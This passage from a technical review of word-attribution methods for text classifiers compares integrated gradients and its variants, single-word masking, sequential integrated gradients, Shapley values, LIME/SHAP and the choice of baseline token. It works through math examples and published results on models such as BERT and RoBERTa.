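UDIG has the smaller gap every time, consistent with the idea that a less winding path is easier to integrate. But even its best result is three times the usual 5% threshold. The figures for DIG are also hard to reconcile with the original paper. For DistilBERT on SST2, Sanyal and Ren report an average gap of 3.7% after one round of up-sampling, while Sinha Roy and Kundu report a median of 33.0%. Both papers give a log-odds of −1.229 for DIG in this setting, so they probably ran the same procedure and calculated the percentage differently. Perhaps positive and negative gaps cancel out in Sanyal and Ren's average. If so, DIG's scores fall well short of completeness on typical sentences, even though the formula guarantees it in theory. Sinha Roy and Kundu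 also report better erasure scores for UDIG, but they switched to the mask baseline at the same time.

### Paths that double back

Both methods take extra steps to keep the path monotonic, which Enguehard argues is unnecessary. The sum in DIG can be read as an approximation of a Riemann–Stieltjes integral, a generalization of the ordinary integral in which only the time variable $t$ has to move forward. The path may turn back, because backward moves enter the sum with a minus sign. For a function with a slope of 1 everywhere, a path that goes from 0 to 0.8, back to 0.5 and on to 1 gives 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1, the same total as a direct path from 0 to 1. By this argument, Monotonize could be dropped and the path could run through actual words, which would make the word-approximation error zero.

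The argument is correct for completeness but only partly for sensitivity. Enguehard cites Lundstrom and colleagues for the claim that sensitivity survives on non-monotonic paths, but only the dummy axiom, also called sensitivity(b), does. Lundstrom and colleagues state that completeness does not guarantee the other kind of sensitivity on such paths. For example, with $F = x_1 x_2$ again, a baseline of (0, 1) and an input of (1, 1), only $x_1$ changes, so it should get the full score of 1. But a path that first lowers $x_2$ to 0, then raises $x_1$ to 1, and finally returns $x_2$ to 1 gives the full score to $x_2$ instead. The same could happen in a text with a token that is identical in the baseline and the real input, such as a start marker, if the path moved it away and brought it back. The monotonic condition, which Sanyal and Ren wanted for a different reason, rules this out.

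Bending the path does not answer Enguehard's objection about whole sentences, because all the words still move together. Partway along a path for "the movie was good", "movie" might be close to "film", "was" close to "seems" and "good" close to "fair". Each point would be near a real word, but the model would still be processing a different sentence from the one it classified.

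## Scoring one word at a time

Methods that change one word at a time leave the rest of the sentence intact, so the model never processes a mixture of half-changed words. The simplest method masks each word in turn and needs no gradients. Sequential integrated gradients (SIG) moves each word along its own path. With exact integration, each word's score is the same under both methods.

### Masking a word and measuring the drop

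Let $\bar{x}^i$ be the text with a mask token in place of word $i$ and every other word unchanged. Single-word masking scores the word by the drop in the output:

$$a_i = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$$

Suppose a classifier gives "The plot drags but the acting is warm and funny" a 0.90 probability of being positive. Masking "funny" lowers the probability to 0.78, and masking "drags" raises it to 0.95, so "funny" scores 0.12 and "drags" scores −0.05.

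The method is also called occlusion or leave-one-out. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2020) credits it to Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008) and uses two variants, one that deletes the word and one that replaces it with an unknown-word token. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019) describes a version for phrases that replaces the whole phrase with padding.

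Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with three recurrent networks, a kind of language model in common use before BERT. Their score is the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. If $P(x)$ is the probability of that label for the full text, then

$$I_i = \frac{\log P(\bar{x}^i)}{\log P(x)} - 1$$

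The paper's formula has the opposite sign, which would make helpful words negative, but its reported scores follow this version. Within one text, this score ranks the words exactly as the drop in probability does, but between texts a smaller drop can get a higher score. A word scores 9.5 if erasing it lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.90, but only 0.74 if the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.30, a drop more than twice as large.

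"Masterpiece" has an average score of 104 in a bidirectional LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers) but only 3.3 in a plain recurrent network. Li and colleagues suggest that the gates make LSTMs more sensitive to sentiment words in general. They may be right, but a network that was more confident in its predictions would also produce higher scores.

### A separate path for each word

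Enguehard designed SIG to keep the sentences along the path close to the original. Each word gets its own baseline, which is the text $\bar{x}^i$ defined above, with the embedding of the mask token in row $i$. The score for dimension $j$ of word $i$ is

$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - \bar{x}^i_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x}^i + \alpha (x - \bar{x}^i)\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

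This is the formula for integrated gradients with a different baseline for every word. At $\alpha = 0.5$ on the path for "funny", that word's embedding is halfway between the mask embedding and its own, and the other nine words of the example sentence are exactly as the reviewer wrote them. As with ordinary integrated gradients, a sum over a limited number of steps stands in for the integral. Enguehard then adds up the dimensions and normalizes:

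$$\mathrm{SIG}_i(x) = \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x)}{\lVert \mathrm{SIG}(x) \rVert}$$

The denominator is one positive number for the whole text, so dividing by it preserves the ranking of the words and the sign of each score, but discards the size of the effect. With the L2 norm, scores of 0.40 and 0.30 become 0.8 and 0.6, and so do scores of 0.04 and 0.03. The scores before division are therefore better for comparing words across texts, and Enguehard's software library, tint, returns those.

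### Why the two methods agree

On the path for word $i$, only row $i$ of the grid moves. By the chain rule, the output's rate of change along the path is therefore a sum over the dimensions of that one word, and integrating it gives the total change:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} F\big(\bar{x}^i + \alpha (x - \bar{x}^i)\big)\, d\alpha = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$$

The right-hand side is the single-word masking score. The SIG score for "funny" must be 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12, no matter how the slope varies along the path.

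Enguehard gives this equation as a completeness property of SIG but does not mention that its right-hand side is an established attribution method. The equation also follows from a remark by Sundararajan and colleagues that if the baseline and the input differ in only one variable, completeness requires that variable's score to equal the difference in output. A word is a group of several hundred variables, so here the sum of their scores equals the difference in output.

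Two papers on image models come close to stating that SIG is equivalent to single-word masking. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) score human concepts such as "stripes", represented as directions in a network's internal activity. When the path runs along a single concept's direction, their integral reduces to a difference between two outputs, and they note that this avoids the computation the integral would otherwise need. In *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) apply integrated gradients to one group of pixels at a time. With one feature per group, their method uses only differences in output. Neither paper discusses SIG, so the equivalence is best seen as a short derivation from known results.

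Because of this equivalence, a word's score depends only on the two ends of the path. The outputs for the intermediate sentences cancel out, although Enguehard aimed to keep those sentences meaningful. A bent path for the same word, like those in discretized integrated gradients, would give the same total if the integral were exact. With a finite number of steps, SIG approximates a number that one forward pass on the masked text gives exactly.

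The optional accuracy check in tint compares the sum of all the words' scores with the difference in the model's output between the full text and a text in which every word is at its baseline. SIG can fail this check even when every integral is exact. A proper check would compare each word's approximated score with $F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$, but that difference is the exact score, so anyone who computes it no longer needs the approximation.

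The match depends on three details:

- Masking must insert the same embedding that SIG starts from, in the same position. Deleting a word shifts all the later words and generally gives a different score.
- The dimensions must be summed with their signs. An L2 norm over the dimensions gives a different quantity.
- Both methods must use the same units. SIG usually runs one path per token, so adding up its scores for the three tokens of "unmotivated" is not the same as masking the whole word. If a model can recognize the word from any two of its pieces, masking each piece alone might lower the output by 0.02, for a sum of 0.06, while masking all three lowers it by 0.30. Moving the three tokens together along one path would fix this.

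The integral also gives a score for each embedding dimension, which could be useful to someone studying the embeddings themselves. Li and colleagues erased single dimensions of older word vectors and found that in one set, GloVe, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. The size of a word's value in that dimension correlated with how common the word is. But the usual purpose is to rank words, and for that the dimension scores are summed into one score per word.

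### Which axioms hold

Three properties of SIG follow from the identity. SIG satisfies implementation invariance, because two networks with the same outputs get the same word scores. A word scores zero if masking it leaves the output unchanged. SIG also satisfies linearity before normalization.

Completeness holds for each word separately but generally not for the text as a whole. Each score measures how much the model's output drops from its value on the full text when one word is replaced, so the scores together can count the same change twice or miss it. Aghababaei and colleagues list this as a drawback of SIG. For BERT on the sentiment dataset SST2, Enguehard reports that increasing the number of steps from 10 to 50 only reduces SIG's completeness gap from 4.93 to 4.82. The gap for integrated gradients falls from 0.304 with 50 steps to 0.055 with 250.

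Symmetry is more interesting, because Enguehard argues in an appendix that SIG violates it. The proposed counterexample is a model of two words with $F(a, b) = F(b, a)$, applied to a text that contains the same word $w$ twice. The baseline is (mask, $w$) for one position and ($w$, mask) for the other. Because these differ, Enguehard concludes that the scores are equal only if $w$ is itself the mask token. But by the identity, the two scores are

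$$F(w, w) - F(\text{mask}, w) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F(w, w) - F(w, \text{mask})$$

The two baselines differ only in word order. The model is symmetric, so $F(\text{mask}, w) = F(w, \text{mask})$, and the scores are equal for every word $w$. The same argument applies in longer texts to any two identical words that the model treats as interchangeable.

Enguehard's conclusion still holds in a narrower sense, for single dimensions of different words. Suppose two words have two dimensions each, with $F = (x_{11} + x_{21})\,x_{12}$, all values equal to 1 and a mask embedding of zeros. Swapping $x_{11}$ and $x_{21}$ never changes $F$, but SIG gives them different scores. It gives $x_{11}$ a score of 0.5, because $x_{12}$ belongs to the same word and rises with it. It gives $x_{21}$ a score of 1, because $x_{12}$ stays at 1 along the second word's path. Integrated gradients gives both 0.5.

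### The texts as corners of a cube

A geometric picture helps to compare per-word methods with integrated gradients. A text of two words corresponds to a square. Each axis stands for one word, with 0 for masked and 1 for present, so the four corners are the possible texts, from (0, 0) with both words masked to (1, 1) with both present. Three words give a cube, and $m$ words give an $m$-dimensional cube with $2^m$ corners. At a point inside the cube, each word is represented by a vector partway between the mask embedding and the word's own embedding.

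Integrated gradients with a mask baseline follows the diagonal from the fully masked text to the full text. Single-word masking and SIG use only the $m$ edges that meet at the full text, so they never evaluate a text with more than one word masked.

The Shapley value instead follows the edges all the way from the masked corner to the full text, averaged over all $m!$ orders of switching on the words. In a formula, with $F(S)$ for the output when only the words in the set $S$ are present,

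$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(m - |S| - 1)!}{m!}\,\big[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\big]$$

Each bracket is the change in output along one edge, and a 25-word text has about 16.8 million edges for each word. Single-word masking uses only one of them, the edge where all the other words are present. In the Shapley value, that edge has a weight of $1/m$, or 4% for 25 words. The edge where all the other words are masked has the same weight.

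*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) connects the Shapley value with integrated gradients. Suppose each feature moves from its baseline value to its input value in many tiny steps instead of one jump, and the Shapley value treats every step as a separate feature. Almost all random orders of the steps then follow a path close to the straight line from baseline to input, and as the steps shrink, the result approaches integrated gradients.

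Schut and colleagues built a method between the two, which switches on groups of features in random order and integrates gradients within each group. They tested it on images by setting pixel values to zero, starting with the highest-scoring, and averaging the model's output as more of the image was removed. A lower average is better. On ResNet50, an image classifier, the average was 0.014, compared with 0.060 for integrated gradients.

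The advantage is less reliable when the test replaces pixels with values that differ from the method's baseline. Schut and colleagues tried every pairing of five baselines for the method and the test. Their method beat integrated gradients in all five pairings where the baselines matched, but in only 12 of the 20 where they differed. With a black baseline for the method and white replacement pixels in the test, for example, it scored 0.183 and integrated gradients scored 0.080. The experiments did not cover text.

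### Three models with two words

Let $x$ and $y$ measure how present two words are, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and suppose that each formula below also holds for values in between. The text is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). All three models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the text.

| Output | Masking and SIG | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6x + 0.4y$ | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
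| $xy$ | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $x + y - xy$ | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

In the additive model $0.6x + 0.4y$, each word has the same effect whether or not the other is present, so the route does not affect the scores.

If the output is $xy$, it is 1 only when both words are present. Masking either word lowers it from 1 to 0, so each word scores 1, and the scores add up to twice the change from masking both. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the diagonal from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The slope with respect to $x$ is $y$, which rises from 0 to 1, so $x$ scores 0.5.

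With $x + y - xy$, either word is enough to make the output 1. Masking one word leaves the output at 1, so both words score 0, although masking both would lower the output to 0. The slope with respect to $x$ along the diagonal is $1 - y$, which again averages 0.5.

All three are cases of $ax + by + cxy$, where $c$ is the interaction between the words. Masking scores the words $a + c$ and $b + c$. This counts the interaction twice, so the sum of the scores differs from the true total by $c$. Integrated gradients splits the interaction equally, giving $a + c/2$ and $b + c/2$. With more words, the interactions become more complicated, but single-word scores fail to add up for the same reason.

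*Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses $xy$ to show how much scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives $y$ a score of 1 and $x$ a score of 0. SIG uses this path to score $y$. To score $x$, it starts from (0, 1) and again gets 1. Each score is correct for its own baseline, but adding them mixes the two baselines.

It is no accident that the last two columns of the table agree. Each formula is linear in $x$ when $y$ is fixed, and linear in $y$ when $x$ is fixed. For any number of words, a function with this property has equal integrated gradients and Shapley values. At the point $\alpha$ on the diagonal, the slope for a word is its average effect if every other word were independently present with probability $\alpha$. Averaging over $\alpha$ gives each set $S$ of other words the weight

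$$\int_0^1 \alpha^{|S|} (1 - \alpha)^{m - |S| - 1}\, d\alpha = \frac{|S|!\,(m - |S| - 1)!}{m!}$$

which is the weight in the Shapley formula.

Real networks can curve between the corners, and then the methods give different scores. Sundararajan and Najmi use the example of $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, with a baseline of zeros and an input of (5, 1). The output rises from 0 to 216. Integrated gradients splits this into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while the Shapley value splits it into 170 and 46. Single-feature masking gives 215 and 91. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value differ only because of how the function behaves at points inside the cube, which for a language model are inputs with partly masked words.

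### Negation and repeated evidence

The product $xy$ is a rough model of negation. Suppose a classifier labels a review negative because of the phrase "not good", and neither word alone would have this effect. Single-word masking gives both words full credit, because removing either one changes the prediction.

More realistically, "good" has an effect of its own. Let $x$ stand for "not" and $y$ for "good", and let the output be a positivity score of $y - 2xy$. It is 1 for "good" alone, 0 for "not" alone and −1 for "not good". Masking gives "not" a score of −2 and "good" a score of −1. Integrated gradients gives −1 and 0. The zero is the average of the effect of "good" without "not", which is 1, and its effect with "not", which is −1, so it does not mean that the model ignores "good". The masking score of −1 is more useful for explaining what "good" does in this particular sentence, but the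 two masking scores add up to −3, so they cannot be used to divide the total change of −1 between the words.

Masking can also show that a model mishandles context. If a model ignored "not", masking "good" would lower its positivity score instead of raising it. Li and colleagues found errors of this kind by looking for words with negative scores, meaning that removing them improved the prediction. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", labeled strongly positive, "bonehead" scored −0.82, presumably because the model took it as criticism. In a negative review with the line "i should be enjoying this", "enjoying" scored −0.81.

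Repeated evidence causes the opposite problem. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", and either word is enough to settle the prediction, masking either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero. A reader could conclude that the model relied on neither. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) raise this objection to leave-one-out, arguing that masking one token may make another more important. One alternative they test searches for a good order for masking the tokens, so that a word can get credit after its substitutes are masked.

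These interactions can change the ranking of a third word. Suppose the output is $0.6(x + y - xy) + 0.2z$, where $x$ and $y$ are "superb" and "brilliant" and $z$ is "catchy", which has a small independent effect. Masking ranks "catchy" first, with scores of 0, 0 and 0.2, while integrated gradients ranks it last, with 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. If the pair instead has an effect only when both words are present, as in $0.3xy + 0.2z$, masking ranks "catchy" last, with scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and integrated gradients ranks it first, with 0.15, 0.15 and 0.2.

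Words can seem redundant only because their scores are measured in probability. Suppose each of two words raises the difference between a classifier's logits by 3, starting from 0. The probability is 0.50 with neither word, 0.953 with one and 0.998 with both. Masking either word therefore lowers the probability by only about 0.045, whereas integrated gradients gives each word about 0.25. If the scores are measured in logits instead, the model is additive and both methods give each word 3. Switching to logits would not remove redundancy that arises deeper in the network.

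A more general remedy is to vary the context. The masking score for a phrase depends on the words around it, so *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* replaces the neighboring words with samples from a language model, measures the effect of masking the phrase in each version, and averages the results. The effect of "superb" then shows up in versions where "brilliant" has been replaced. However, the average describes the phrase across many plausible sentences, so it is less informative about the sentence the model actually classified.

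### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP also work by masking, but they mask many words at once. Both approximate the model with a formula that gives each word a fixed contribution:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^m \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is masked. LIME runs the model on many randomly masked copies of the text and chooses the values of $\phi_i$ that best fit the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Single-word masking is the special case where the only copies are the full text and the $m$ texts with one word masked. The formula can then fit every output exactly, and $\phi_i$ equals $F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$.

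SHAP is a family of methods based on Shapley values. One of them, KernelSHAP, fits the same formula but weights the copies so that the answer, over all possible masks, is exactly the Shapley value. Apart from the full and fully masked texts, which the formula must match exactly, a copy with $|z|$ of its $m$ words present has the weight

$$\frac{m - 1}{\binom{m}{|z|}\,|z|\,(m - |z|)}$$

In a ten-word text, a copy with one word masked has a weight of 0.1, as does a copy with nine words masked. A copy with five words masked has a weight of about 0.0014. In practice, KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the masks, so its scores are estimates.

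Methods called SHAP also differ in how they fill in absent features, which can matter as much as the averaging. Sundararajan and Najmi compare two of these methods. Baseline Shapley takes the missing values from one fixed baseline, as masking does. The second method averages the model's output over data that agree with the features still present. In their example, the model is $y^2$ and ignores $x$, but in the data $x = 5$ occurs only with $y = 5$. Knowing that $x = 5$ therefore reveals $y$, so the second method gives $x$ a score of about 11.25, the same as $y$, while Baseline Shapley gives $x$ zero.

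## What stands in for an absent word

Masking and integrated gradients both compare a text with a version in which something is missing. Most language models have no input that means "nothing here", so a substitute has to fill the gap, and the choice of substitute affects what the scores mean. The table lists the usual substitutes for "masterpiece" in the review "It's a masterpiece."

| Stand-in | What the model receives | Question the score answers |
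|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | An embedding of zeros | What do the numbers in this word's embedding add? |
| Padding token | The filler that makes short texts as long as the others in a batch | What changes if filler takes the word's place? |
| Mask token | The placeholder for a hidden word | What does the word add to what the model can infer without it? |
| Unknown-word token | The token for words outside the vocabulary | What changes if the word is unreadable? |
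| Mean embedding | The average of all the embeddings in the table | What sets this word apart from an average token? |
| Deletion | "It's a." | Does the shorter text get a different output? |
| Likely substitutes | "It's a classic", "It's a failure" and so on | How does this word compare with others that fit here? |

Deletion works only for per-word methods, because integrated gradients needs an embedding in the word's place to start its path from. The mask token works for both, but its meaning depends on whether the surrounding words are visible. When single-word masking hides "masterpiece", BERT can still predict from "It's a" that a noun is probably missing. Integrated gradients starts with every word masked, which leaves BERT no context, so its scores explain the difference between the model's output for the review and its output for a row of masks.

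Some tokens should be the same in the baseline as in the text. For a translation model, Sundararajan and colleagues set every embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers. Aghababaei and colleagues also keep the markers. A token that is the same in both gets a score of exactly zero, so all of the attribution goes to the words.

### Criteria that pull apart

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output close to zero. By completeness, the scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the text and for the baseline, so with this baseline they account for nearly the whole output. Zero is a poor target for a two-class probability, though, because a baseline with a 0.01 probability of being positive is strongly negative to the model. The neutral value is 0.5, which corresponds to equal logits.

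A baseline needs more than a neutral output. "Superb acting, dreadful plot" might get a probability of 0.5, but attributions measured against it would depend on its words as well as those of the review being explained. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same point about images. A tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can give it a score of zero for "elephant", but attributions measured against the altered picture may reflect artifacts of that change. They therefore want the baseline to carry no signal.

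This is hard to guarantee. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. A value of zero means that the patient is dying, not that the measurement is missing. If a patient's level really were zero, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give that input no importance, because the method multiplies the average slope by the difference between input and baseline. Black pixels likewise get no importance when the baseline is black. In text, no ordinary word has exactly the same embedding as the mask token, so a word is unlikely to lose all its importance this way. But if a stand-in's embedding happened to be close to that of "excellent", "excellent" would tend to look unimportant.

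The same article discusses averaging the scores over many baselines drawn from a distribution, so that no single value is invisible to the method. This helps, but it requires choosing a distribution.

The remaining criterion is that the baseline should resemble the model's training inputs, since the model's output on anything very different may mean little. The zero vector does poorly on this criterion. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that it is not a valid input for a text model, but they found that it works well. They explain that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, which would make zero the limiting case of an unimportant word. This argument is weaker for BERT, which adds a position vector to each word's embedding and rescales the sum, so even a zero word embedding reaches the first layer as a vector of normal size.

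De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, object that using zeros assumes the zero vector carries no information. Their method, DiffMask, instead learns a replacement vector and a rule for where to put it, with the aim of replacing as many words as possible while keeping the model's prediction. The learned vector counts as uninformative because it disturbs this particular model least.

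Researchers disagree about the padding token. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) uses it because models supposedly learn to treat it as uninformative, since it appears regardless of a text's content. Enguehard calls it untrained, but Sinha Roy and Kundu suspect that training does update its embedding. The attention mask counts against the first view. In normal use, this setting stops the real tokens from drawing any information from padding, so the model doesn't need to learn that padding is uninformative, and a baseline with visible padding is a new kind of input.

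The unknown-word token has a similar weakness in RoBERTa, whose tokenizer can build any word from smaller pieces and so almost never produces it. The mean embedding at least lies in the middle of the real ones, but it gives a rare word fragment the same weight as "the", and the model never receives it as an input either.

A stand-in that is familiar to the model may also fail the requirement that it have no meaning. The mask token is familiar to BERT because BERT was trained to predict the missing word wherever the token appears, and this training gives the token a meaning.

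### Substitutes from a language model

Real words are the most familiar stand-ins. In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt argue that deletion and the unknown-word token can measure a model's sensitivity to grammar. Suppose a classifier treats ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting "masterpiece" then lowers the positive score whether or not the word carries sentiment, and deleting many other words may do the same. In a negative review, the same deletions change nothing, because the classifier treats the broken grammar as negative too.

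Their method, OLM, fills the gap with words $w$ that a language model considers likely in the context, and averages the results:

$$a_i = F(x) - \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\, F(x_{\setminus i}, w)$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$, and $F(x_{\setminus i}, w)$ is the output with $w$ in its place.

In an example from Harbecke and Alt, RoBERTa correctly classifies "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. They used BERT to draw 100 substitutes for "forced". The most frequent were "familiar" (nine times), "warm" (four times), and "ancient" and "cold" (three times each). The probability of the negative class stayed at 1 with "cold" but fell to 0.0007 with "warm". This probability averages about 0.55 over the 43 draws they list, which would give "forced" a score of about 0.45. Deletion, the unknown-word token and three gradient methods, including integrated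 gradients, do not give "forced" a high score.

It is not obvious that the high score is the better one. RoBERTa evidently treats "warm, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as praise, which is a striking mistake, but the mistake comes from "warm". The score for "forced" is high largely because several of its substitutes are strongly positive. This is a reasonable answer to the question of why the writer's choice of word mattered, and a less direct answer to the question of what "forced" contributed. (Harbecke and Alt also propose a companion measure, OLM-S, which is the standard deviation of the output over the substitutes. It ignores the actual word altogether and measures how sensitive the model is to that position.)

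The choice of stand-in greatly affects the scores. The table gives the correlation between OLM's scores and those from other methods, computed within each text and then averaged. The task in MNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in CoLA it is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

| Compared with OLM | MNLI | SST2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
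| Unknown-word token | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Gradient times input | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The low values for CoLA make sense. One of its correct sentences is "They can sing." Deleting "They" leaves "can sing", which a good grammar classifier should reject, so "They" gets a high score. A language model would replace "They" with a word like "We" or "You", which keeps the sentence correct, so "They" gets a score near zero.

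These correlations show that the methods differ, but not which is more faithful. Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that no general test exists. They add that a substitute can be grammatical and still make no sense for the task, and that even good language models sometimes produce ungrammatical text.

### Padding against the mask token

Enguehard argues that because the mask token replaced random words during BERT's training, its embedding should ideally be as close to one word as to any other, whereas an untrained padding embedding could happen to lie near a word with a specific meaning. However, the training objective does not require the mask embedding to be equally far from all words, so the experiments are stronger evidence than this geometric argument.

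Enguehard ran the same methods with both baselines on three models and three sets of film reviews. Each cell of the table gives the result with padding, then with the mask token. More negative log-odds and higher comprehensiveness are better.

| Dataset and model | IG: log-odds | IG: comprehensiveness | SIG: log-odds | SIG: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | −0.954 → −1.96 | 0.251 → 0.445 | −1.993 → −2.02 | 0.466 → 0.473 |
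| SST2, RoBERTa | −0.726 → −1.44 | 0.227 → 0.405 | −1.346 → −1.62 | 0.398 → 0.440 |
| SST2, BERT | −0.658 → −0.981 | 0.235 → 0.345 | −1.30 → −1.19 | 0.393 → 0.392 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | −0.474 → −1.50 | 0.186 → 0.534 | −2.157 → −1.95 | 0.585 → 0.564 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | −0.499 → −1.35 | 0.169 → 0.441 | −0.856 → −1.37 | 0.291 → 0.404 |
| IMDB, BERT | −0.577 → −1.58 | 0.117 → 0.302 | −1.96 → −2.12 | 0.352 → 0.364 |
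| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | −0.424 → −0.540 | 0.208 → 0.341 | −0.753 → −0.533 | 0.378 → 0.331 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | −0.360 → −0.787 | 0.151 → 0.354 | −0.771 → −0.869 | 0.318 → 0.361 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | −0.795 → −1.19 | 0.201 → 0.307 | −1.55 → −1.52 | 0.360 → 0.390 |

Integrated gradients does better with the mask token on both metrics in all nine settings. Sufficiency also improves in all nine, for example from 0.273 to 0.151 for DistilBERT on SST2.

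Comparing the log-odds columns requires some caution, because the test seems to have changed along with the baseline. Gradient times input has no baseline, so its scores should be the same in both sets of results. For BERT on IMDB, its comprehensiveness is almost the same (0.087 and 0.089), but its log-odds changes from −0.654 to −0.291. This is probably because the log-odds test replaces the top words with whichever token serves as the baseline, while comprehensiveness deletes them, so comprehensiveness is the safer measure. For DistilBERT on SST2, the log-odds of gradient times input hardly changes (−0.402 and −0.412), so the new baseline probably accounts for most of the large gain of integrated gradients there.

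Enguehard describes SIG as robust to the choice of replacement token, which is fair on average. A SIG score compares the text with a version in which only one token differs, so an odd replacement is less likely to distort the output than when it replaces every word. However, the mask token raises SIG's comprehensiveness from 0.291 to 0.404 for RoBERTa on IMDB and lowers it from 0.378 to 0.331 for DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes. RoBERTa does better with the mask token on all three datasets, while DistilBERT and BERT show no consistent preference. The choice of token may therefore matter for SIG and single-word masking, especially with RoBERTa.

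The choice of baseline can also determine which method scores better. In Enguehard's results, discretized integrated gradients has higher comprehensiveness than ordinary integrated gradients in all nine settings when the baseline is padding, and in none when it is the mask token.

### The baseline behind UDIG's results

UDIG, the variant of integrated gradients that keeps its anchor words near the straight line, uses the mask token as its baseline. Sinha Roy and Kundu justify this choice with the near-zero criterion and report the model's output for texts that repeat a single token.

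| Text made up of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

For texts of about 25 tokens or more, the mask token gives outputs much closer to zero, but for very short texts neither token's output is close. Several values exceed 1, so these outputs are not probabilities. If each is the logit for a single class, a value near zero need not mean a neutral prediction. For example, with a logit of 0.05 for one class and −2 for the other, the first class would have a probability of 0.89.

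A bigger problem is that the comparison between UDIG and integrated gradients changes both the path and the baseline. UDIG's scores come from a mask baseline. On SST2, the scores that Sinha Roy and Kundu give for integrated gradients match, to the third decimal, those that Sanyal and Ren obtained with a padding baseline. Enguehard reports the missing results, for ordinary integrated gradients with the mask token.

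| Method and baseline (SST2) | DistilBERT: log-odds | DistilBERT: comprehensiveness | BERT: log-odds | BERT: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, padding | −0.950 | 0.248 | −0.670 | 0.237 |
| UDIG, mask | −1.653 | 0.389 | −1.024 | 0.293 |
| IG, mask | −1.96 | 0.445 | −0.981 | 0.345 |

With the same baseline, the straight path does better than UDIG on DistilBERT. On BERT it has slightly worse log-odds but clearly better comprehensiveness. It also has higher comprehensiveness for both models on IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, although the IMDB samples differ (about 650 reviews for UDIG and 2,000 for Enguehard). These figures come from separate experiments, so small differences mean little. But changing the token alone improves the scores as much as UDIG does, or more, so these results give no reason to credit UDIG's bent path with the improvement.

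### Evidence against the mask token

Aghababaei and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the mask token. They tested integrated gradients on their RoBERTa model, which rates how goal-directed a text is. They tried four baselines (zero, mask, padding and mean) on four collections of texts, with 300 steps for each baseline.

| Baseline | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Output at the baseline | Completeness gap |
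|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Among the best | Lowest at most lengths | Slightly larger than with mask |
| Mask | Worst | Nearly constant, but higher than with zero | Smallest |
| Padding | Among the best | High for long texts, with a peak for short ones | Among the largest |
| Mean | Among the best | Highest for long texts, with a peak for short ones | Among the largest |

They chose zero as the baseline. They report that the choice of baseline has a weak overall effect on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but that the mask token does worse and the difference is statistically significant. The near-zero criterion suits their model better than a sentiment classifier because their rating scale runs from negative to positive, with zero as neutral.

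The mask token had the best numerical accuracy but the worst faithfulness scores, so the completeness gap is not a reliable guide to choosing a baseline. Aghababaei and colleagues also express this gap as a fraction of $F(x) - F(x')$, which depends on the baseline. A smaller percentage therefore does not necessarily mean a smaller error.

It is unclear why the two studies disagree. The architecture can't be the whole explanation, because Enguehard's RoBERTa models gained a great deal from the mask token. The tasks differ, and Aghababaei and colleagues remove words by the absolute size of their scores. Their model, after training on ratings, may also handle mask tokens less well than the sentiment models do. For a new model, it is sensible to try several baselines and compare them with the same test, preferably one whose replacement token is not among the baselines.

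### Can a model forget the mask token?

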